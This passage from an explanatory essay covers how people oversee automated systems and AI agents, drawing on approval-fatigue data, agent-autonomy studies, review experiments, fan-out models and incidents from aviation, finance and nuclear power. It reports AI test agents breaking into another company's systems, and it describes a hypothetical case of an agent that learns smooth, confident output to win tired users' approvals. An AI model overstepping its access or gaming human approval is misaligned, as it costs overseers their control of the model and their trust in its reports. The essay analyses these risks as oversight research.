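The testers were working in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose, so a programmer protecting a company's database would probably do better than 13.6%. The decline over the session is also less certain than it looks, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. The comparison is therefore between different people, and those who had already answered 50 requests may have clicked faster from the start. Still, most of these professional testers approved a command they should have refused, even though they knew someone was evaluating them.

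Anthropic was testing *auto mode*, a replacement for human approval in which another AI model checks the agent's actions and blocks the risky ones. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 dangerous commands (89.0%). Of the 116 it allowed, the testers had refused only 6, so requiring human approval as well would have raised the share stopped to 89.6%. If the two checks had failed independently, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116. They may have refused fewer because the commands that got past the model also looked less alarming to people.

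Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it had a commercial interest in this result. In its own earlier, less favorable test of auto mode, the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Many users had already stopped approving each step. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off, and about half of active command-line users had written a rule that allowed some commands to run without approval. Without an automatic check, these users' commands would often have run unchecked. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps.

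### Watching and interrupting

An operator who lets the agent run is on the loop and has to keep up with it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) timed how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was stopped by the user. The median run lasted about 45 seconds, so the user could typically wait and then read the result. One run in a thousand lasted longer than about 25 minutes in late September 2025 and over 45 minutes by early January 2026, although the figure then fell somewhat.

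Few people will watch text scroll past for 45 minutes, and those who try face the same problem as the watchers in Mackworth's Clock Test. They also have a lot to watch, since Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, according to a later Anthropic study covering October 2025 to April 2026.

Experienced users supervise differently from new ones:

| | New users | Experienced users |
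|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent runs with full automatic approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Runs that the user interrupts | About 5% | About 9% |

Experienced users use automatic approval more and also interrupt more, because once automatic approval is on, they can stop the agent only by interrupting it. Users who approve every step can refuse a request instead, so they rarely have to interrupt. Anthropic also suggests that experienced users have a better sense of when to step in, and concludes that they have not given up on oversight.

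That is plausible, but the figures don't establish it. If users interrupted at random, on average once every 15 minutes of agent work, they would interrupt about 5% of runs lasting 45 seconds and about 10% of runs lasting 90 seconds. The whole increase could therefore occur without anyone paying closer attention, if experienced users give the agent jobs that take twice as long. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

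Users interrupted to supply missing information or a correction in 32% of cases, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. In other cases, they already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. Most of these reasons are routine, so the interruption rate is weak evidence of how often people would catch a dangerous action.

The agent can also stop by itself and ask. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. The operator then doesn't have to notice the problem, but this works only when the agent recognises that it is unsure, because an agent that confidently misunderstands its instructions will carry on.

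People seem to supervise agents less closely as the work gets harder. Anthropic used Claude to classify individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. It found some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on the most complex. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes classified actions as having human involvement when they had none.

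Monitoring and time to intervene are also of little use if people do not recognise a warning or have no reason to stop. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI reports that one of its teams had noticed unexpected behaviour in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff investigated but advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. After a further problem in early July, OpenAI made some fixes and resumed this kind of test on 7 July. The breach took place between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI had two weeks after the alert to stop, but the leaders responsible for incident response had not grasped the significance of what the agents were doing.

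### Reviewing finished work

Reviewing the result takes the least attention while the agent is running, and it is safe as long as someone can undo whatever the agent did. In Anthropic's data on other companies' agents, only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that takes 200 actions would take one or two irreversible ones, though some tasks will involve many and most will involve none.

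People miss a lot even when they have time to review an agent's work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research tool whose agent uses a web browser. The tool shows the agent's plan, a description of each action, and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

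In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once, as people who use agents often want to do. Leaving out runs that hit technical problems or ran out of time, the person and the agent together got the following results:

| Task | Wrong results |
|---|---|
| Put a particular pizza in an online shopping basket | 1 of 9 |
| List all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site | 5 of 10 |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

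In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of the three got the right answer. The information was on the screen, but buried in a long, repetitive record of the agent's actions.

The second study therefore tested three kinds of summary: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to the evidence, and a checklist of the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. But the participants' comments suggest why the flowchart did worst. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart shows the steps more clearly than details such as a misread price,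 which can make an answer wrong even when the steps are sensible.

For the third study, the researchers built the checklist into the full record and linked each item to the relevant screenshot. They compared this version with the original display on eight tasks, half of which had wrong answers. Participants could use the web freely and had a soft limit of five minutes per task.

| | Original display | New display |
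|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time per task | 3 min 53 s | 3 min 41 s |
| Average time when they caught an error | 4 min 31 s | 3 min 50 s |
| Confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The small rise in correct judgements amounts to two answers out of the 48 judged with each display. Calculated from the averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report, participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with both the old display and the new one. The improvement came entirely from two people no longer rejecting a correct answer. The new display helped people find errors faster, but it also made them more confident when they were wrong.

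With 12 participants, the study can't measure any of these differences precisely. The increase in misplaced confidence is barely statistically significant, and the time saved on caught errors narrowly misses significance. The study does provide fairly good evidence of how hard the job is. The participants were familiar with agents, knew their task was to look for mistakes and had nearly four minutes for each answer, but they still missed almost half of the wrong answers. Several said they wouldn't check so thoroughly in everyday life.

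### Whether oversight degrades the overseer

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out that designers can't test everything an agent might do, because an agent is meant to work out its own steps. Someone therefore has to judge its actions while it runs, which takes attention, critical thinking and knowledge of the subject. They argue that extended use of AI weakens all three, and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer".

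Supervision is difficult partly because users want the agent to finish their task but are also supposed to stop it if it goes wrong, so every refusal delays their own work. They cope by taking shortcuts, and keep using them because they work most of the time. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

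The argument combines two kinds of decline that need different evidence. The first is fatigue during a session, which rest may cure, and the experience of Anthropic's testers is reasonable evidence for it. The second is a loss of skill over months or years. For this, Mitchell and colleagues rely largely on studies of people using AI to write, learn or make decisions, not supervising agents. Trials such as Shen and Tamkin's make a long-term loss plausible, but the evidence for "degrades the overseer" is stronger for fatigue than for lasting loss of skill.

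#### Careless approvals as training signals

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop that could make the problem worse. AI companies commonly train models on human feedback and often judge agents by how many tasks they complete and how often users disapprove. If a company counts a tired user's approval as a success, training may favour whatever gets tired users to approve, such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. These make careful reading less likely, so the next round of approvals is even less reliable.

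Tiredness can reverse what training rewards. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that one version of an agent makes bad proposals 4% of the time and mentions its doubts, which leads users to refuse another 2% of its proposals unnecessarily. A second version makes bad proposals 8% of the time but never expresses doubt.

| | Agent that mentions doubts | Smoother agent |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals by an alert user, who catches 90% of bad proposals | 5.6% | 7.2% |
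| Refusals by a tired user, who catches 14% of them | 2.6% | 1.1% |

A company that trains for its users' approval would end up with the more careful agent if those users were alert. If they were tired, it would end up with the agent that makes twice as many mistakes, even if nobody at the company wanted that.

Mitchell and colleagues present the loop as a possibility and don't claim that anyone has observed it in a deployed agent. The nearest evidence they cite is that people prefer and trust chatbots that flatter them, which suggests that approval can reward the wrong behavior. The loop matters more if companies train heavily on users' clicks. Mitchell and colleagues note that companies increasingly use feedback from AI models instead, and worry that this leaves people less able to correct the system. This shift would also reduce the damage from careless human approvals.

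#### Three objections

Mitchell and colleagues dispute the view that the effects are modest and that people will adapt as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise when the plan is already under way. They also cite a growing number of reports of fading attention and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI, and they argue that agents are changing faster than people can adjust.

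The difference between judging a page and authorising an action is a good counterargument. The brain study is a weak one because it concerned essay writing and didn't measure anyone's ability to supervise. Anthropic's usage data show that people have adapted to agents by approving fewer steps individually and interrupting more often. Nobody has shown that this habit helps them catch more serious mistakes, and people can adapt by learning to click faster as well as by learning where an agent goes wrong.

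Mitchell and colleagues partly agree that better explanations and records would solve the problem. But they argue that people have to read and judge explanations too, that explanations can inspire unwarranted trust, and that no display can fix an overlong shift or a reviewer who doesn't know the subject. The Magentic-UI studies support the point about trust, but they don't show that better tools can't work. The checklist was a first attempt, tested on very few people, and it did save some time.

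The last objection is that human oversight will become unnecessary once AI systems reliably do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated such systems, that safety rules require oversight now, and that an agent serving people with conflicting needs will always fail some of them. They also point out that training on users' preferences can't replace oversight if those users have stopped paying attention.

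These replies weaken the claim that agents will soon need no checking. The legal requirement is irrelevant here, because a law can require oversight that doesn't work. The replies also don't answer a more practical objection, that a person doesn't have to do the checking at every step. In Anthropic's experiment, an automatic check stopped over six times as many dangerous commands as people did, and it didn't get worse as the session went on. Mitchell and colleagues include automatic checks among their remedies, alongside batch review and breaks, so they might accept much of this objection. A person would still have to decide what the automatic check should block and handle its mistakes.

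### How many agents one person can supervise

Robotics researchers were asking how many machines one person could run long before coding agents existed. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, named that number and related it to how long a robot can work alone and how much attention it needs. In terms of AI agents,

fan-out = 1 + (time an agent runs unattended ÷ time each request takes)

If each agent runs for 20 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of attention, one operator can supervise at most 1 + 20 ÷ 4 = 6 agents. While one agent runs, the operator has just enough time to attend to the other five.

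This works only if the agents' requests never overlap. If all six agents call at once, the last one waits 20 minutes for the operator. Even without overlap, the operator has no spare time, because six 4-minute requests fill the whole 24-minute cycle.

Real requests come at irregular times, so the next table uses a standard queueing model in which running times and request times vary randomly around the same averages of 20 and 4 minutes.

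| Agents | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait before the operator responds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32% | 0.7 minutes |
| 4 | 60% | 2.6 minutes |
| 5 | 72% | 4.0 minutes |
| 6 | 81% | 5.7 minutes |
| 8 | 93% | 10.4 minutes |

*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. On that basis, the sensible limit in this example is four or five agents, not six.

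An agent that has paused for approval only loses time while it waits for an operator. The wait can be dangerous if an agent has gone wrong and is still working, because the operator then has less time to stop it. An operator who is busy with another agent may not even know that something is wrong.

Cummings and Mitchell included such delays by adding the waiting time to the time each request takes:

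fan-out = 1 + (time unattended ÷ (time each request takes + waiting time))

With an average wait of 4 minutes, the fan-out in the example falls from 6 to 3.5. In a simulation where one person supervised four military drones that had to reach their targets on time, including waiting time lowered the predicted number of drones per person by up to 67%. Even with a highly automated system that needed people only for exceptions, the reduction was 36%. The largest source of delay was operators failing to realise that a drone needed them, rather than the queue.

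These percentages come from drones on a tight schedule, whereas many coding tasks can wait. Cummings and Mitchell also meant their formula as an upper limit, not a forecast. In simulations they reviewed, people managed from 1 to 12 aircraft. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that in Olsen and Wood's tests with simulated robots, the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight, and that they expected this number to depend heavily on the task.

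For AI agents, the formula also treats the length of a run and the time needed to check it as unrelated. With Claude Code's 45-minute runs and the 4 minutes that people spent checking an answer in the Magentic-UI study, the formula gives a fan-out of 12, meaning that one person could supervise 12 agents. But 45 minutes of an agent's work will usually take much longer than 4 minutes to check. If checking takes one minute for every five minutes that the agent works, the fan-out is 6 however long the runs are.

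An operator can supervise fewer agents at once when the agents work faster. If a new model finishes the same 20-minute task in 10 minutes and a person still needs 4 minutes to check the result, the fan-out falls from 6 to 3.5. The operator can still check only 15 results an hour, so the faster model doesn't increase the amount of checked work unless each check becomes shorter or less thorough.

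## Ways of giving the operator more time

Designers can help an operator act in time by delaying the harm, giving an earlier warning or shortening the operator's own steps. They can also limit how much goes wrong before anyone intervenes.

### Pausing or slowing the process

Pausing a process gives the operator extra time equal to the length of the pause, if the operator keeps working during it. Slowing the process has a similar effect. If a limit had cut Knight Capital's orders to a tenth in 2012, and losses had fallen in proportion, the firm would have lost about $5 million in 5 minutes instead of $51 million.

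The best-known pause came on 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* summarises the official account. Between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., a fund manager's algorithm sold about 35,000 E-mini contracts, whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. Buyers became scarce, and by 2:45:28 orders to buy SPY, a fund that tracks the same index, had fallen to a quarter of their morning level.

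At that moment, a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted E-mini trading for five seconds. According to IFM (2011), a futures-industry institute, traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the halt, but the exchange did not carry them out. Prices then steadied, and the E-mini began to recover, followed by SPY.

CME Group, which owns the exchange, testified that futures and shares had fallen almost in step until the halt. The futures then stopped falling, while shares, which had no such halt, kept falling steeply. This comparison is the best evidence that the halt helped, although CME had an interest in saying so. The safeguard responds to extreme price movements, some of which would reverse anyway. SPY also recovered without a halt of its own, perhaps because its buyers were watching the E-mini. The halt probably helped, but a single event can't show how much.

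The five-second halt gave people very little time to think, so it mainly allowed new orders to arrive. The fund manager's algorithm kept selling until 2:51, when prices were already rising. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee thought the halt had worked well but might be too short after major news. Regulators soon began testing five-minute pauses for individual shares, which are long enough for a trader to find out what is happening.

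A pause has drawbacks even when it works. People who urgently need to trade can't, and those who expect a halt may rush to sell before it starts. Halting one market can also send orders to another that is still open, so the new pauses applied to a share on every US exchange at once.

Some processes are dangerous to pause. A database, for example, may be unusable if an agent stops halfway through reorganising it.

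### Reaching a safe state without help

A nuclear reactor can't simply stop either. After operators shut down the chain reaction, radioactive decay in the fuel produces heat at about 6% of full power at first, and roughly 0.5% after a day. If nothing removes this heat, the core can melt.

Westinghouse designed its AP1000 reactor to remove the heat for 72 hours without operators, pumps or mains power. The *AP1000 Design Control Document* describes how the cooling works after an accident in which the reactor has not lost its coolant:

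1. Valves open automatically and connect the reactor to a heat exchanger inside a large tank of water. The valves also open if they lose the air pressure that normally holds them shut.
2. The heat exchanger is higher than the reactor's main pipes, so hot water rises into it, cools and sinks back without a pump.
3. After about two hours, the water in the tank starts to boil.
4. The steam condenses on the inside of the steel vessel around the reactor, and a gutter returns the water to the tank.

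A separate supply of water cools the outside of the steel vessel, and the size of that supply sets the 72-hour limit. Oriani (2019) quotes an NRC task force that credited the design with 72 hours of cooling "with no operator action required". This is 144 times as long as the 30-minute rule allows. The crew can use the time to diagnose the fault and bring in water, equipment and experts.

"No operator action" means only that the reactor should stay safe if the crew does nothing; the clean-up may be much more expensive than if they had acted. If the power stays off for about 24 hours, the plant automatically opens valves that release the reactor's pressure, so that water from the tank can flow in by gravity. This keeps the core cool, but Westinghouse wants it to happen rarely, partly because it would cause long outages. Waters (2014), in *Draft Responses and AP1000 DCD Mark-ups for Levy Condensate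 Return RAI Questions*, forwarded a draft analysis in which operators act by hand to keep the gentler cooling going for longer.

The NRC had asked for this analysis after changes to the system that returns condensed water to the tank. Its staff wanted to know how long the heat exchanger could work, and what Westinghouse meant by claiming an "indefinite" time. Their preliminary view was that it would work well beyond 72 hours. The 72-hour figure rests on calculations and component tests, since no AP1000 has had to cool itself for three days after a real accident.

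The method depends on having a safe state to reach, and reaching it has drawbacks. A car that stops by itself may block a motorway lane, and a false signal can shut down a plant that is working normally.

### Limiting how far a failure spreads

A company can give its engineers more time by sending a software update to a few machines first. If the update is faulty, the engineers may be too late to protect those machines, but they can withdraw it before it reaches the rest, which may number in the millions.

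CrowdStrike, a security company, did not do this with an update it released on 19 July 2024. Its software runs deep inside the Windows operating system, where an error can crash the whole computer. The update used 21 pieces of information, but the software supplied only 20. When the software looked for the missing one, it read memory it should not have read, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that the company released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that 8.5 million machines crashed.

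CrowdStrike found and withdrew the faulty update in 78 minutes, which is reasonably fast, but this did not fix machines that had already crashed. People had to repair many of them by hand, and it took until 29 July for about 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows installations to be back online.

CrowdStrike already released new versions of the software itself in stages, first to its own computers and then to early adopters. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. The faulty update, however, was a set of rules for detecting attacks, which the company sent out quickly to protect customers against new threats.

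If CrowdStrike had sent the update to 1% of those 8.5 million machines and waited two hours before continuing, 85,000 machines would have crashed, assuming its engineers still took 78 minutes to stop the release. If it had waited only one hour before sending the update to another 10%, 935,000 would have crashed. The wait between stages has to be longer than the time the engineers need to notice a fault, trace it to the update and stop the release.

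This fault was well suited to staged release because it crashed machines soon after they received the update. Detecting rarer faults requires a larger first group. If an update crashes one machine in 10,000, then by the rule of three about 30,000 machines have to receive it for a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash.

Some faults don't appear during the wait. The software that supplied 20 pieces of information instead of 21 had reached customers months earlier, through a process that included staged release. Nothing went wrong then because no rule yet used the 21st piece, and several sets of rules sent out in March and April also worked. Staging would very probably have contained the July crash, but the earlier staged release had not revealed the underlying mistake.

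CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) concludes that the company should release these rules in stages too. The company now sends them to successively larger groups, waiting after each step to collect data, and engineers can withdraw the rules if they find a problem. Customers also have more control over when they receive them. However, if the stages take six hours, the last customers remain exposed to a new attack for six hours longer, so a company might reasonably shorten the waits when an attack is already spreading.

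### Warning earlier and in stages

An earlier cue gives the operator more of the total time window. When a fault develops gradually, a designer can usually provide an earlier cue by lowering the alarm threshold, but this causes more false alarms.

Suppose a machine normally runs at 300 °C, and its thermometer gives a reading every minute with random errors that have a standard deviation of 4 °C. A fault raises the temperature by 1 °C a minute, and damage starts at 340 °C.

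| Alarm threshold | Approximate warning before damage | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 320 °C | 20 minutes | One in about 7 years |
| 316 °C | 24 minutes | One every 3 weeks |
| 312 °C | 28 minutes | 2 a day |
| 308 °C | 32 minutes | 33 a day |

Lowering the alarm threshold from 316 to 308 degrees gives the operator 8 more minutes but produces about 700 times as many false alarms. An operator who hears 33 false alarms a day will probably respond to alarms more slowly, and the delay could be longer than the 8 minutes gained.

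Staged warnings can reduce this conflict. The machine could show a quiet notice at 308 degrees, when the operator only needs to check the trend, and sound an alarm only at 320. An operator who sees the notice has already begun to understand the problem when the alarm sounds.

*When there is no rush to take over* (2026) tested staged warnings with 32 people in a driving simulator. The automated car was approaching its motorway exit, where the driver had to take control. Some requests to take over came in a single stage, while others came in three stages, first information, then a warning and finally a command. Drivers received the requests as speech, moving images or both.

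With three stages, drivers looked at the road and took over sooner, needed less time to prepare and were better prepared mentally. They also trusted the system more and found the task less demanding. The benefit was greatest for people who waited for the final command before starting to take over. It was also greater for women, but a difference between subgroups of 32 people could easily be due to chance.

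The result applies to takeovers that the car can predict, such as those at an exit marked on its map. If its sensors have only just detected a fallen load, the car can't issue the request in three stages. For predictable takeovers, staged requests could be combined with the adaptive time budgets that researchers have proposed for cars.

### Keeping the operator engaged

Operators notice trouble sooner if they have recently done the job themselves. The best direct evidence is *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996). In three 30-minute sessions, participants did much the same simulated flying tasks as in the 1993 complacency experiments, while an automatic routine monitored the engines.

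In the middle of the second session, one group took over the engine task for 10 minutes and then handed it back. In another group, only people who had been monitoring badly did this. For everyone else, the task stayed automatic.

All groups detected few failures in the first 40 minutes. The two groups that then took manual control for 10 minutes detected significantly more failures afterward than before. The experiment continued for only about 40 more minutes, which is too short to tell whether an operator would need 10 minutes of manual work every hour or every week.

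Giving manual work only to people who need it disturbs the others less, but it requires measuring how well each person monitors the automation. Measuring this was possible in the simulator because the automation failed often. In a real control room, failures may be years apart, so a company would have to create artificial ones to find out who misses them.

Manual control also has drawbacks. The participants had two other tasks at the same time, and a person usually runs a process less precisely than the automation does. Each handover is also another chance for a mistake, so a company should schedule handovers for quiet periods.

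Airline guidance follows the same approach, mainly to preserve skill. The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) tells US airlines to encourage pilots to fly whole departures and arrivals by hand, at least periodically. The captain should decide when, based on the weather, traffic, time of day, crew's experience and condition of the aircraft. Pilots should also practise with different parts of the automation switched off, including the flight director.

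The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) adds that pilots on average fly by hand for only a small part of each flight, usually take-off and landing. It recommends including surprises in training, because pilots know the standard exercises so well that their performance may not show their real skill. In one suggested exercise, pilots fly the last 20 miles to the runway by eye, without the flight director, automatic thrust or guidance from air traffic control. They would then practise the mental skills that had faded most among the pilots Casner and colleagues tested.

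Nobody knows how much practice at flying by hand pilots need. The FAA advises against quotas such as 10 hours a month unless an airline has scientific evidence for them. EASA, the European regulator, wants airlines to balance automation against manual skill. Neither regulator's guidance is binding. According to Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis*, EASA's 2025 update recommends a risk assessment when pilots fly by hand. This is sensible, since practising on a full aircraft in busy airspace and bad weather could cause the kind of accident the practice is meant to prevent. Simulators avoid that risk but take pilots away from paid flying.

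### More time for people who supervise AI agents

The user of an AI agent has to divide limited attention among many actions, most of them harmless. Mitchell and colleagues list more than twenty remedies, drawn mostly from earlier research on automation, but have not tested them. They describe two as new: tracking whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise, and tracking whether an agent's style changes as its reviewer tires.

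#### Reversible actions and limits on approval

If the operator can undo an action, they still have time to intervene after the agent has acted. An agent that moves deleted files to a recycling bin for 30 days gives its user a month to notice a mistaken deletion. An agent that holds each outgoing email for 10 minutes gives its user only that long to notice a mistake.

Reversibility also reduces the number of actions that need approval beforehand. Mitchell and colleagues recommend specifying what an agent may do without asking, so that people can focus on what matters. If users had to approve only irreversible actions, which made up 0.8% of the total in Anthropic's data, someone who now answers 100 requests a day would answer about one. Even if that request took five minutes, the user would save nearly half an hour compared with judging all 100 properly.

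The time saved depends on sorting actions correctly. A list of permitted actions is safer than a list of forbidden ones, because an action nobody thought of will still need approval. It is also more annoying, because the agent will stop more often to ask about harmless actions. Actions that are reversible one at a time may be hard to undo together. For example, restoring yesterday's customer database becomes harder once staff have entered a day's orders into the new one.

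#### Batch review

In batch review, the agent finishes a logical unit of work and then shows all its changes at once. The user can see how the changes fit together and doesn't have to return to the task every few minutes.

Larger batches are more likely to contain a mistake. If each step has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a batch of 20 steps has an 18% chance of containing at least one error, and a batch of 50 has a 39% chance. An early error may also spoil everything after it, so the user loses more work by finding it at the end. The agent must not do anything irreversible before the review, because the review would come too late to prevent it.

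More time to review does not guarantee a good review either, as the Magentic-UI studies showed.

#### Planted errors

A company can insert a known error into the agent's work to see whether the reviewer catches it. Airports similarly add images of weapons to X-ray scans of luggage. If a reviewer misses planted errors, Mitchell and colleagues suggest a break, a change of task or retraining.

The method also makes errors more common, which may help reviewers notice real ones, since people report more faults when faults are common. To raise the share of bad requests from 1% to 10%, a company would have to make about one request in 11 a fake. Reading the fakes would waste a lot of reviewers' time, and may annoy those who work out what is happening.

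Measuring one reviewer's catch rate with planted errors takes time. If a reviewer catches 14 of 20 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%. At one planted error per working day, even those 20 take a month. The company also has to make sure that a planted command does nothing if the reviewer approves it.

Anthropic's auto mode experiment showed that a planted command can measure inattention. It did not test whether people become more careful when they know to expect planted errors.

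#### Breaks and rotation

Enforced breaks, shifts and rotation aim to have an alert person on duty when something goes wrong. Rotation can mean moving people to another task or having them do the same task without AI, much like the brief returns to manual control in the 1996 experiment. Mackworth's watchers also recovered after a telephone call interrupted them, so a change of activity probably helps for a while.

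The main drawback of rotating reviewers is the handover, because the person taking over a long-running agent has to learn what it has done and what it is about to do. Two-hour shifts with a 15-minute overlap require 12.5% more staff time. A poor handover can also leave the new reviewer understanding less than the tired one did.

#### What the evidence covers

| Remedy | How it gives the operator time | Evidence |
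|---|---|---|
| Reversible actions | Extends the time available beyond the action | Familiar from other software; Anthropic's data suggest that most agent actions qualify |
| Limits on what needs approval | Leaves more time for each important request | Proposed; depends on sorting actions correctly |
| Batch review | Removes most interruptions | Proposed; studies of finished work show that people miss many errors |
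| Planted errors | May shorten noticing | Tested as a measure of attention with an agent; proposed as a way to improve it |
| Breaks and rotation | May shorten noticing | Laboratory support from other monitoring tasks; proposed for agents |

Mitchell and colleagues warn that measuring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers may use the data to judge performance. People also adapt to what a company measures. If the company treats a short review as a sign of carelessness, a reviewer can leave the window open for a minute without reading anything. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence that people dislike designs that make them rely less on AI, so a company may face pressure to remove the designs that work best.

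### When nobody answers

With any of these methods, an operator may still be asleep, busy or too slow to respond before the deadline. In badly designed software, nobody may have chosen what happens when a request times out, and the program could carry on as if someone had approved it.

The designers should therefore choose a default in advance. There are three main candidates:

| Default | Suitable when | Fails when |
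|---|---|---|
| Hold | The system can wait safely | Harm continues during the wait, or the system stops halfway through a change |
| Reduce scope | Part of the work is safe without supervision | The remaining work depends on the part that stopped |
| Roll back | The system can restore an earlier state that is known to work | Other people or systems have already acted on the new state |

An agent waiting for permission to delete a database can hold, or reduce its scope to tasks that only read files. If an agent has already installed a new version of a website and error messages start to appear, rolling back is usually better, because holding would leave the broken version in use. Rolling back does not always fix the problem. After the CrowdStrike crash, the company restored the earlier rules, but many crashed machines could not receive them.

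Designers also have to decide how long to wait before the default begins. The wait can't be longer than the time available minus the time the default takes. If harm will occur in 40 minutes and rolling back takes 10, the system has to start the rollback within 30.

If the wait is too short, the system may start rolling back while someone is repairing it. In the earlier example of crews with a median time of 12 minutes, a 30-minute timer would run out on 6% of crews who were already working on the problem. An "I'm working on it" button could stop the timer, but the system then needs a second limit in case the person who pressed it gets stuck.

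Finally, the system has to report its actions to the operator. The pilots of Air France flight 447 received control without a clear explanation of why the autopilot had disconnected. An agent that undoes its own changes overnight should leave a message listing them, or an engineer may make the same changes again the next morning.

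## When a machine should act without waiting for a person

The collision of two aircraft above Überlingen, Germany, on the night of 1 July 2002 is a leading example of why a machine should sometimes overrule a person. One crew followed an automatic collision warning while the other followed an air traffic controller's instructions, and all 71 people on board the two aircraft died.

### Two instructions, seven seconds apart

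A Boeing 757 cargo plane and a Tupolev Tu-154 with 69 people on board were both cruising at 36,000 feet. Each carried TCAS, a system that exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and, when a collision threatens, tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. The times below come from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency.

| Time (UTC) | Before impact | What happened |
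|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | 50 s | TCAS announces traffic in both cockpits |
| 21:34:49 | 43 s | The controller starts telling the Tupolev crew to descend |
| 21:34:56 | 36 s | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; the Tupolev is starting down, and the Boeing follows about 2 seconds later |
| 21:35:03 | 29 s | The controller repeats his instruction |
| 21:35:19 | 13 s | The Boeing crew report their descent, but the controller does not hear them |
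| 21:35:24 | 8 s | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | 0 s | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The controller was working alone at two screens and on two radio frequencies while a colleague rested, a practice managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had disabled his visual conflict warning and his direct telephone lines. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger about two minutes before the collision and tried eleven times to phone him. His radar picture refreshed only every 12 seconds, and he told the Tupolev crew that the other aircraft was on their right when it was on their left.

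A simulation by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, found that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed TCAS. The controller's plan might have worked too, because the Tupolev had descended 1,110 feet by the time of the collision and would have passed well below the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level. The accident therefore doesn't prove that TCAS's manoeuvre was better than the controller's. The two crews needed to follow a single plan in the last minute, but they were following different ones. TCAS is the better source for that plan because it coordinates both aircraft automatically and doesn't depend on one busy controller hearing a radio call.

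The rules at the time were unclear. Pilots were already supposed to follow TCAS over a controller under training guidance from 1997, which is quoted in a letter from ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency. But ICAO's *Procedures for Air Navigation Services* also left pilots "full authority" to choose the best course of action. Under the British version of the current rule, UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, pilots must follow the warning even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. The controller must not try to change the flight path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over.

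Pilots still fly the manoeuvre themselves. The Boeing's captain began to respond in about two seconds, so 36 seconds was plenty of time to obey a warning. The Tupolev crew spent some of that time discussing which instruction to obey, a question the rule now settles in advance.

### Shutdowns and emergency braking

If certain measurements in a nuclear reactor cross their limits, the protection system drops control rods into the core without any action or approval from operators. This stops the chain reaction within seconds. Operators can also start a shutdown themselves.

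At Three Mile Island, the reactor automatically shut down about eight seconds into the accident and started emergency cooling about two minutes in. Both responses were correct, but within minutes the operators cut the cooling back. The human insight that limited the damage came only about two hours later.

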